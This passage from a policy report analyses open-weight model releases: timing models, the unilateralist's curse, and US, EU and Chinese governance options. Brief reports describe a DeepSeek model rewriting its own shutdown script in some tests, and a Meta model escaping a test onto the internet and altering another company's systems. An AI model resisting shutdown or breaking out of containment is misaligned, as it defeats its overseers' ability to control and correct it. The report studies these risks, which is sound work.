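The first part is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never closes. The second part allows for the window closing before either side finishes. Defenders need almost five months on average at a deployment rate of 2.5 per year, and two years at a rate of 0.5. Attackers with a rate of 4 per year find a substitute in three months on average.

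The next table applies the formula to two sets of Commey's rates. Some of the windows in the table are as long as the delays before the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GPT-2 came out.

| Length of window | Faster defenders, slower attackers (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slower defenders, faster attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 7% | 1% |
| 14 days (GLM-5.3) | 9% | 2% |
| 264 days (GPT-2) | 66% | 11% |
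| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No end date | 72% | 11% |

In the right-hand column, waiting longer than GPT-2's 264 days achieves almost nothing, because attackers nearly always succeed first. In the left-hand column, a long window works fairly well, but a two-week window mostly fails.

These rates are assumptions, and a software maker can sometimes fix an urgent flaw in days. If defenders needed only two weeks on average, a 14-day window would succeed about 62% of the time against the slower attackers. A developer may therefore gain more by helping defenders work faster than by adding weeks to the delay.

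Attackers may be faster than Commey's baseline assumes. If their average wait matched the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in hacking, their rate would be between 1.7 and 3 a year, and the one-year chance in the left-hand column would fall from 70% to between 45% and 58%. Commey warns against treating the lag as the attackers' wait, because a comparable model isn't the same as a working attack.

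The formula also covers only one typical defender, but a large bank may install repairs within a week while a small clinic never hears of them. A partner may also leak the model during the window. Commey therefore recommends tying the end of the window to results, such as tested repairs, the number of systems protected, and help for organizations that can't manage alone. These results would also give Thinking Machines a way to measure whether society is ready. A developer would still need a deadline, or one slow software maker could delay a release indefinitely.

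### Comparing the choices

Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving defenders time before publication, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing with minimal restrictions. The comparison adds up the benefits and harms to society, so it may favour a different policy from the one that is most profitable for the company. Future effects count for less than immediate ones, and publication carries an extra penalty because nobody can undo it.

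Under the baseline assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years performs slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. The exact length means little because it is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed. To test how much the result depends on the assumptions, Commey varied 13 of them together in 2,048 combinations. Immediate publication with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, and the defender-first window was best in 31.3%. Commey repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges for the same assumptions.

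| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps control | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window, or immediate publication with safeguards | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Publication with minimal restrictions | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions that Commey chose, not the chances that a policy is right. Keeping control wins about four times as often in the wide ranges as in the narrow ones. A company could make such a model favor almost any policy by choosing its assumptions carefully. Also, 118 of the window's 642 wins were close to a tie.

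The result depended heavily on the assumed level of opportunistic misuse. Keeping control was best in only 2.5% of cases when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The benefits of openness mattered almost as much. The speed of sophisticated attackers mattered less. Keeping control was best in 25.3% of cases with the slowest attackers and 12.9% with the fastest. Arguments about whether China or a criminal gang would get a similar model anyway therefore leave out much of what should decide a release.

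The good results for publication with safeguards partly depend on how many opportunistic attackers the safeguards deter. In the baseline, Commey assumes they deter 62%. That may be too high for a popular model, since an amateur can often download a copy whose safeguards someone has already disabled. But most amateurs can't run a model that needs 64 specialized chips, with or without its safeguards.

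Nobody has measured most of the quantities that would settle these questions, including how long attackers and defenders take to find a substitute and how many new attackers publication would create. Developers could collect some of the evidence during their staged releases. Z.ai, for example, could publish how many of the 2,436 flaws had been fixed by August 28 and how long each repair took to reach users.

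## Why one company's decision may not be enough

A company can test its model thoroughly and delay the weights for months, and the public may still get an equally dangerous model from a competitor that did neither. Some researchers therefore want release norms, meaning shared expectations or rules about when companies may publish weights and after which checks. The argument for such norms has four premises:

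1. A company bears only part of the harm its published model may cause.
2. One publisher is enough to give everyone a model.
3. A company that holds back achieves little if an equal model appears elsewhere.
4. Better safeguards benefit every developer, so each company invests too little in them.

If these are true, companies that each make a sensible decision for themselves can still produce a bad result together.

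### The company's share of the harm

Suppose criminals use a published model to empty a thousand bank accounts. The banks and their customers lose the money, while the developer loses some reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Commey writes a developer's payoff as:

payoff = profit − χ × harm

Here χ (chi) is the share of the harm that the company treats as its own cost. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented and are for a company with a χ of 5%.

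| Decision | Profit | Benefit to everyone, profit included | Harm | Company's payoff | Society's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risky model | 60 | 150 | 200 | 50 | −50 |
| Keep it closed | 40 | 100 | 20 | 39 | 80 |
| Publish a safer model | 10 | 300 | 60 | 7 | 240 |
| Keep it closed | 80 | 150 | 20 | 79 | 130 |

The company publishes the risky model and keeps the safer one closed, and both choices are wrong for society. Commey gives reasons to expect both errors. Publishing a model can attract developers or undercut a competitor, while the misuse harms people outside the company. Keeping a model closed brings in subscriptions and user data, and the company loses nothing when outsiders can't use the model to defend themselves.

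Stricter liability would correct only the first error. The company would keep the risky model closed if it had to bear more than about 11% of the harm. But it would keep the safer model closed even if it had to bear all of the harm, because the formula leaves out benefits to other people.

Much of the harm from releasing model weights can fall on people outside the company. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The victims bear that harm, even if the developers' reputations also suffer. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a $20 billion company caused $500 billion of damage, it could pay for at most 4%. Its managers may still care about the other 96%, so χ depends partly on their conscience, which outsiders can't measure.

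### How the most optimistic company decides for everyone

Companies might publish dangerous models too often even if they cared only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects everybody. A harmful action then goes ahead as soon as one of them overestimates its value. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and released a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

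Suppose a model is too dangerous to publish, and each of n companies has a chance p of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the formula for an attacker's repeated attempts applies here too:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a model's weights, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. With twenty companies, it is 88%. This can happen even if no company is reckless or biased. As the number of independent estimates grows, their average tends to get more accurate, but the highest estimate gets further from the truth, and here the highest estimate determines whether a release happens. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winner has often overestimated the item's value.

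Unlike the people in this model, AI companies also want to make money. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that the conclusion about too much action no longer follows without a shared concern for the common good. This is right but incomplete, because financial incentives affect companies differently. A company that sells access has a financial reason not to publish, so it hardly belongs in n. One that needs attention has a reason to believe reassuring test results, which raises its p. Only a handful of companies now have both a leading model and a reason to publish it. With five such companies, the chance that at least one makes the mistake falls to 41%, which is still about four times the chance for a single company. A thief or an employee who leaks the weights would add to n.

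### What one careful company can change

If one of the ten companies never published a dangerous model, the chance that somebody publishes one would fall only from 65% to 61%. If all ten instead halved their error rate to 5%, the chance would fall to 40%.

Restraint by one company can still help. In this example, there is a 39% chance that none of the other nine companies publishes, in which case the careful company has kept the model off the internet. If another company publishes an equal model a few months later, defenders have at least gained those months.

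The premise also depends on which models count as equal. Özcan and colleagues contrast two models from May 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 with minimal restrictions, and R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. But those benchmarks didn't measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous. And Anthropic sells its leading models as closed products anyway, so keeping Opus 4 closed wasn't necessarily a sacrifice for safety.

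One company's release can also change the checks another company applies. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy of comparing each new model with the strongest open-weight model in four fields of risk, including cyberattacks and biology. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a weaker model goes through standard procedures, while one that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee. So if Moonshot released an open-weight model that was better at hacking than any existing one, DeepSeek could then use its standard procedures for a model that would previously have needed the committee's approval.

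### Who pays for safeguards that everyone can use

Every company that releases model weights could use a reliable way to stop people from training away a model's refusals. Suppose the research would cost $50 million and the result would be worth $10 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $100 million, but no single company would spend $50 million to gain $10 million, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish the method.

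Casper and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. Efforts to develop them may fail, and even a good safeguard resists only a limited amount of tampering. The need for safeguards may also grow with model size. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a protected model and a copy without safeguards is wider for larger models.

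Developers of open models also share a reputation. Özcan and colleagues warn that one serious case of misuse could turn the public against open models in general. A careless company could therefore ruin careful companies' business, and it has no reason to consider that loss when deciding how much to spend on safety.

Companies pay for some of this work. OpenAI published its method of worst-case fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines credits along with research on data filtering by Anthropic, the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI. Thinking Machines also announced grants for outside researchers to use its fine-tuning service, which should help safety research and may bring the company customers. The premise is that companies still invest too little, though nobody has measured the shortfall.

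Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. If companies jointly promised not to sue these researchers, more safety work would get done at almost no cost to the companies.

### How much companies' practices differ

The October 2025 survey by Casper and colleagues, which found tests of an altered model only for gpt-oss, also looked at four other kinds of safeguard. It also covered image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes. The table shows how many models had documents that mentioned each safeguard.

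| Safeguard | Ten text model families | Six image and video models |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training that resists tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of a deliberately altered model | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 | 0 |

Even in the first row, the amount of detail varied. IBM gave the subject a whole section, Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences, and DeepSeek and Z.ai wrote nothing about it. Casper and colleagues stress that a company may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and they didn't judge how well any of the safeguards worked.

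Özcan and colleagues found similar differences in July 2025. Meta had published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type in. Developers had no common standard for deciding when they could safely publish an advanced model. A few weeks later, OpenAI released gpt-oss along with its worst-case tests. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released similarly capable open models without comparable evaluations.

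Practice has improved since then, but companies still mean different things by testing a model without its safeguards. Thinking Machines' test of Inkling was milder than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's may be milder still. DeepSeek's new policy requires tests in all four risk areas before any open release, but ChinaTechNews mentions only removing the external filters, which would leave the model's trained refusals in place. A model could then pass DeepSeek's test by refusing to answer, but fail OpenAI's.

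These differences matter because the company with the weakest test is the most likely to publish a model's weights by mistake. They don't show that any company has already done so.

### Errors that companies share

The 65% figure holds only if companies make mistakes independently, but they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use many of the same tests. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one published a dangerous model would be 10%, the same as for a single company. If they shared one judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 38%.

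Shared errors do make the curse smaller, but the differences in testing suggest that companies' errors are far from identical. Shared errors are also dangerous, because ten companies that rely on the same faulty test can agree that a model is safe and be no better informed than one. A norm should therefore require companies to share their results but let them use different tests. It could, for instance, require a second assessment by people who use different methods.

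### A common rule can be wrong too

When companies decide separately, one that is too cautious does little harm, because another can release a similar model. A shared rule that is too strict would keep useful models from everyone, and one that is too lax would encourage every company to release models it should withhold.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone have usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. According to the essay, people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general principle of deferring to the group would hold back progress even more. It recommends debating the specific harm instead, but acknowledges that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for more caution.

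Bostrom and colleagues raise much the same objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg's leak of secret documents about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than the ones who caused damage. They add that acting alone may have corrected for too much obedience to authority in the past, but that such obedience is less of a problem in modern science, where researchers win prizes for being first.

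Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) offers a more practical way to tell these cases apart. Society often lets optimists go ahead because somebody can catch their mistakes later. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials are designed to find such problems. The curse matters most when such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong put future AI in all three groups.

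Publishing weights is harder to undo than most AI decisions, because nobody can recall the model if later tests go badly. A regulator can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, but people will have gone without a useful model in the meantime. These considerations favour a rule that applies only to models that could cause severe harm, with regular reviews.

### Rules that protect incumbents

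Large companies have more lawyers and lobbyists than small ones, and may use them to shape shared rules that keep competitors out. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei (2026) replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

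His answer deals with bans, but a rule can favour incumbents in less obvious ways. If every developer had to pay $5 million for safety tests, the tests would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. In Habibi's theory, discussed earlier, companies with a large lead also have a reason to make open development less efficient.

The danger is real, but letting each company write its own rules doesn't remove commercial interests from the decision. A good rule would apply to any model with a given dangerous ability, whoever made it, and exempt models that clearly lack it. Public money could pay for small developers' tests. The body that decides should publish its reasons so that outsiders can check whether it treats similar models alike.

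Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can leave out people who decided long ago that the action was a bad idea and never developed the means to take it. For this reason, a committee of companies that publish weights would probably lean towards release, and a committee of companies that sell closed models would lean against it. Neither committee would represent the hospitals that might use a model or the people whom criminals might harm with it.

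### Too many vetoes

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one body can block a release. If ten bodies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution.

The next table compares four ways to decide. It assumes that each of ten judges is wrong about 10% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

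| Rule for publishing | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a safe model stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can approve | 65% | Almost zero |
| One judge decides for everyone | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | About 0.01% | About 0.2% |
| All ten must approve | Almost zero | 65% |

A majority vote does best by far, and Bostrom and colleagues also find that it does well in their model. But its tiny error rates depend on the judges making their errors independently. If all ten judges relied on the same faulty test, every figure in the table would be 10%. The veto objection is therefore a good argument against requiring unanimous approval, but not against deciding together.

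### Which kind of norm the argument supports

The strongest case is for sharing information, because it helps companies correct their mistakes, spreads the benefit of safety research and leaves each company free to decide. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a recent example. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but agreed the payment in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Other developers can now look for the same behaviour in their own models.

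Sharing information about a model's risks may not be enough to prevent a harmful release. Details of a test that checks whether a model can help make biological weapons might help somebody build a weapon, and well-informed people can still disagree about whether a release is safe. A company that fully understands the risk may release the weights anyway, because other people would bear most of the harm.

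Shared thresholds go further by raising the amount of evidence every company should have before it publishes. In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, a sole decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but each member of a group of four should wait until their estimate is larger than its typical error.

Under the same assumptions, suppose four companies consider a harmful release with a true value of −1. Raising their threshold for publishing from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of them publishes from 50% to 9%. It also cuts the chance that a mildly useful model, with a value of 0.5, is published from 99% to 77%. If one company keeps its threshold at 0, the chance of the harmful release is 21%, more than twice what it would be if all four complied. Thresholds therefore have to be shared to work well, and they can't move up with each new release. DeepSeek's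 policy doesn't meet these requirements because it relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits.

A binding decision by outsiders is justified in fewer cases, such as when a model could cause severe, irreversible harm and the company would still gain from publishing it. DeepSeek's ethics committee can't fully solve that problem. 刘 reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) that the committee's members come from the company's own teams, including management, product and operations, with outside experts joining when necessary. 刘 also doubts whether companies will keep their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests.

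Companies do sometimes accept a disadvantage voluntarily. According to the same article, OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. But both companies keep their best models closed, so these delays are weak evidence of what a publisher of open weights would do under pressure.

For most models, shared information and a common minimum standard are enough. An outside body should have the final say only over the most dangerous models, and no member should be able to block a release alone. The body would also need to cover most of the companies able to publish such models. If it fully controlled releases by five of the ten companies in the first example, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one of the other five published the dangerous model.

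## Who could set common release rules

Governments are the obvious candidates to decide whether companies may release the most dangerous models, because they can punish companies that ignore their decisions. But governments disagree about how to treat open weights, and so do the companies they would regulate. In July 2026, American companies argued publicly over what the US government should do.

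### The dispute over Chinese open models

The dispute began after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. *Beyond Kimi K3* (CISS, 2026), an article from Tsinghua University, describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world at the time. Reports soon followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes the idea as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Such a ban would have affected many businesses. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter that August were Chinese and open-weight.

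On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other organizations published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. They add that closed models aren't safe by default, since people can steal or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. They also argue that if society depended on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

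Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied on July 27, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He also opposed the ban, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. To deal with misuse, he wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

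Both sides think open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. They would also deal with improper distillation through targeted rules instead of a general ban on open models.

Amodei and the signatories disagree most about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. In his example, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver even in the best case. The signatories mostly discuss cyberattacks, where a software maker can sometimes release a fix within days. Each side may be right about its own example, so there is good reason to judge hacking and biology separately.

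The signatories' emphasis on demonstrated harm is harder to defend, because the evidence would come too late to withdraw published weights. Amodei's proposal deals with this problem by testing models before release, though such tests can miss dangers.

The signatories have the stronger case on concentration, because a business that can download a good model doesn't depend on Anthropic's prices or rules. Amodei answered in August that open models solve only part of the problem, since people still need a lot of computing power to train and run them (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

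Most of these companies also stood to gain from their own proposals. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs open models, Microsoft rents it out, and Meta was about to announce new open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal. He also called for tighter limits on selling chips to China, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales.

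Even identical tests would give closed developers such as Anthropic a commercial advantage, because they can add filters to a model that fails and try again, while open developers have to make the weights themselves safe. But this advantage reflects a real difference in risk between closed and open models.

### The objection to an approval agency

According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Anthropic has proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, called this "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. Kahn reports that Sacks objects that models would wait in line for approval, that the rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, and that the United States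 would fall behind China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints.

The first objection depends on how many models the agency has to test. Suppose it can test two models a month and companies submit three. The backlog grows by one model a month, so after a year 12 models are waiting and a new one has to wait six months. The government could prevent this by hiring more testers or by testing only the most capable models. It could also set a deadline after which a company may release its model, but then an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through.

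In reply to the second objection, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. Kahn adds that restaurant safety rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. But a restaurant costs far less to start than a leading AI company, so the comparison is only mildly reassuring.

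The objection about China is the hardest to answer, because an American agency can't make a Chinese company wait. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But those rules don't require a company to get approval before publishing weights.

### Five candidates compared

Rules on releasing weights can come from several sources besides a new agency. The table compares five candidates. China's entry is the third version of its national AI safety framework, published in September 2026.

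| Candidate | Whom it binds | What it asks for before release | What happens if a model fails | Reach over weights published abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review framework | Developers of closed models who volunteer | Up to 30 days of government access | Not public | None |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer models in the EU | The company's own tests, if the model poses systemic risk | Fines or an order to withdraw the model | Broad in law, weaker in practice |
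| China's Framework 3.0 | Nobody directly | Assessment by the company, with outside checks | No penalty of its own | None of its own |
| Hosting platforms | People who use the platform | Whatever the platform decides | The platform can remove the files | Only copies on that platform |
| Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework | Developers who choose to follow it | Tests of altered copies and a risk rating | The developer suspends the release | Any developer can adopt it |

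### Pre-release review in the United States

The US government already tests some models before the public gets them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. All of these agreements are voluntary, and all five companies keep their best models closed.

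On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up a second route. He told several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals and banks can strengthen their defences.

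The order doesn't authorize any mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model. Its text doesn't exclude open models either. Officials added that exclusion when they wrote the detailed framework in August. Axios reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

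Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes a narrower exemption, covering open-weight models made by American companies. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, because the government hadn't published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The difference may be small in practice, since the review is voluntary and a Chinese developer wouldn't have to take part.

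The secrecy also makes the results less useful. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that customers won't know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass, or how one model compares with another. A government has good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but it could still publish its verdict and its general standard.

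MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers the review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten a company with export controls. Earlier that summer, after the White House raised a security weakness that Anthropic considered less serious, export controls forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. The controls could take the models offline only because Anthropic was hosting them.

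MacCarthy thinks the review should include open models. He points to a security test in the summer, when Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a mistake by the testing company and altered another company's systems. He sees no reason for Meta to test Muse Spark 1.2 less rigorously just because it planned to publish the weights. The exclusion of open models is also hard to apply to a staged release, because a model like Muse Spark 1.2 could count as closed in August and open in October.

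The government could test a copy of an open model without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is the better answer to the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but it is a weak argument for testing because it shows only that closed models' safeguards are unreliable too.

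CAISI can test open models without the White House's framework, as it did when it assessed Kimi K3 with AISI. But neither institute had the power to stop the model's release.

### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU is the only candidate in the table with binding rules for open-weight developers. The AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risk depends mainly on whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

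The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists four duties for companies that publish models with systemic risk, citing the code of practice that accompanies the Act. They must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, track and report serious incidents, and protect it from cyberattacks. Some of these duties suit closed models better. Protecting the weights from theft matters mainly before publication, and a developer may never hear about some of the incidents it is supposed to track.

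The company does this work itself and doesn't need the EU's approval before publishing the model. If it breaks the rules, the European Commission can fine it or order it to withdraw the model from the European market. Such an order wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including Chinese and American companies. This gives the EU influence over Meta or Alibaba, which have business in Europe to lose. A start-up with few European customers could probably ignore a fine more easily, and Europeans could still download its weights from abroad.

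Under the code of practice, someone who modifies a model also becomes responsible for it if the changes significantly affect its generality, abilities or systemic risk. This closes a gap, since the original developer can't supervise everyone who fine-tunes its model. But the rule is hard to enforce against someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result under a false name.

### China's framework

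On September 14, 2026, the Chinese national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee worked on it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It had published a version in each of the previous two years. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern in the second version about people abusing open-source models.

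TC260 finds fault with both closed and open models. Developers of closed models design the safeguards alone, and outsiders have trouble checking them. With open models, people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and no one can fix every copy. The committee also warns that AI lets people carry out complex cyberattacks by giving plain-language instructions, and that some models have broken out of tests and into real systems. Its first priority is still to promote innovation, while keeping risks under control.

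Under the framework, developers should build safety into each stage of a model's life. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's state radio, quotes an official research institute as saying that companies should assess themselves, outside organizations should verify the results, and regulators should review them and make spot checks. This is closer to a working system than anything the US government has published for open models. It would be stronger if regulators had to finish their checks before the weights were released.

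But the framework is guidance, not law. In an interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can judge companies against it. The framework also lists things people must not do when they download and use open models. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to follow it, particularly if they depend on government support. Foreign developers have much less reason to, as do criminals abroad who download Chinese models.

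### Hosting platforms as a point of control

Most users get open-weight models from a few websites, including Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope. They may then need a cloud company to run them. These businesses can delete files, check who their customers are and refuse to host a model, so a government could enforce its rules through them even when the developer is in another country.

MacCarthy proposes that the United States ban models that fail a safety review and enforce the ban by removing them from the main platforms. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, although some people still get them. He argues that removal would make a model about as unattractive to ordinary companies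 as anything else sold on the dark web.

His argument works best for very large models. Someone with an illegal copy of Kimi K3 would probably have to rent the chips to run it, and a large cloud company could refuse to provide them for that purpose. But the company would first have to find out what its customer was running, which could invade the privacy of many innocent customers. A small model can run on a laptop, so neither the website nor the cloud company would have any control once someone had downloaded it.

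A platform can recognize an exact copy of a banned file, but altered copies are harder to recognize because fine-tuning changes the file. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes methods for tracing a modified version to its original model and for marking weights so that their owner can recognize them later, but skilled people can defeat both. People who upload modified versions also often leave out the original restrictions on use.

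Platforms are better suited to enforcing rules than to making them. Hugging Face signed the July letter and benefits when more people publish models, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both cloud computing and their own AI models. If platforms set the standard, a developer could move to whichever site had the weakest rules. And Hugging Face's decisions don't bind ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba.

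### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

The most detailed proposal for open weights is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. It covers only open-weight models at or near the frontier in a dangerous field, so most models on Hugging Face would face no new requirements. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, which assumed that developers could still monitor or withdraw their models, to cases where they can't.

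A developer judges the danger of a release by four factors:

- Deployment environment covers where and how people will use the model, including the laws that apply and whether anyone is supervising it.
- Threat source means who or what could cause the harm, from a hostile government to an honest user's mistake or a fault in the model.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do once a well-resourced outsider has trained it further.
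- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The risk a release creates depends on the environment, the threats and the model's abilities. A society's resilience determines how much of that risk it can absorb, and a model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount.

Suppose a company hosts a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. It can restrict that ability to vetted security staff and monitor how they use it. If it publishes the weights, hospitals, criminals and foreign agencies all get the model at once, and people will use it in places with no supervision. Publishing makes the first two factors worse, even though the model's abilities stay the same. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

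Openness can also improve the fourth factor, because society can absorb more risk if hospitals and software makers use the published model to repair their systems. Concordia AI and Z.ai also think outsiders may become so good at finding threats that developers can safely raise the thresholds again. This depends on defences improving faster than attackers can make use of the models.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

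| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow up on reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Limit or stage access, for example by hosting the model or letting only approved users download it |
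| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend the release until a new evaluation |

A model can't qualify for the green zone merely by refusing dangerous requests. Once the weights are public, the remaining risk depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training, and it usually doesn't. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore advise developers to allow for more uncertainty than they would with a closed model.

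The framework gives no number for how much lower the open-weight threshold should be. It takes its red lines from the earlier framework and calls for judging the four factors together, without a separate test for each. Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones. The framework also leaves unclear when a model in the yellow zone becomes safe enough to publish. Its example is Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3, which ended with full publication.

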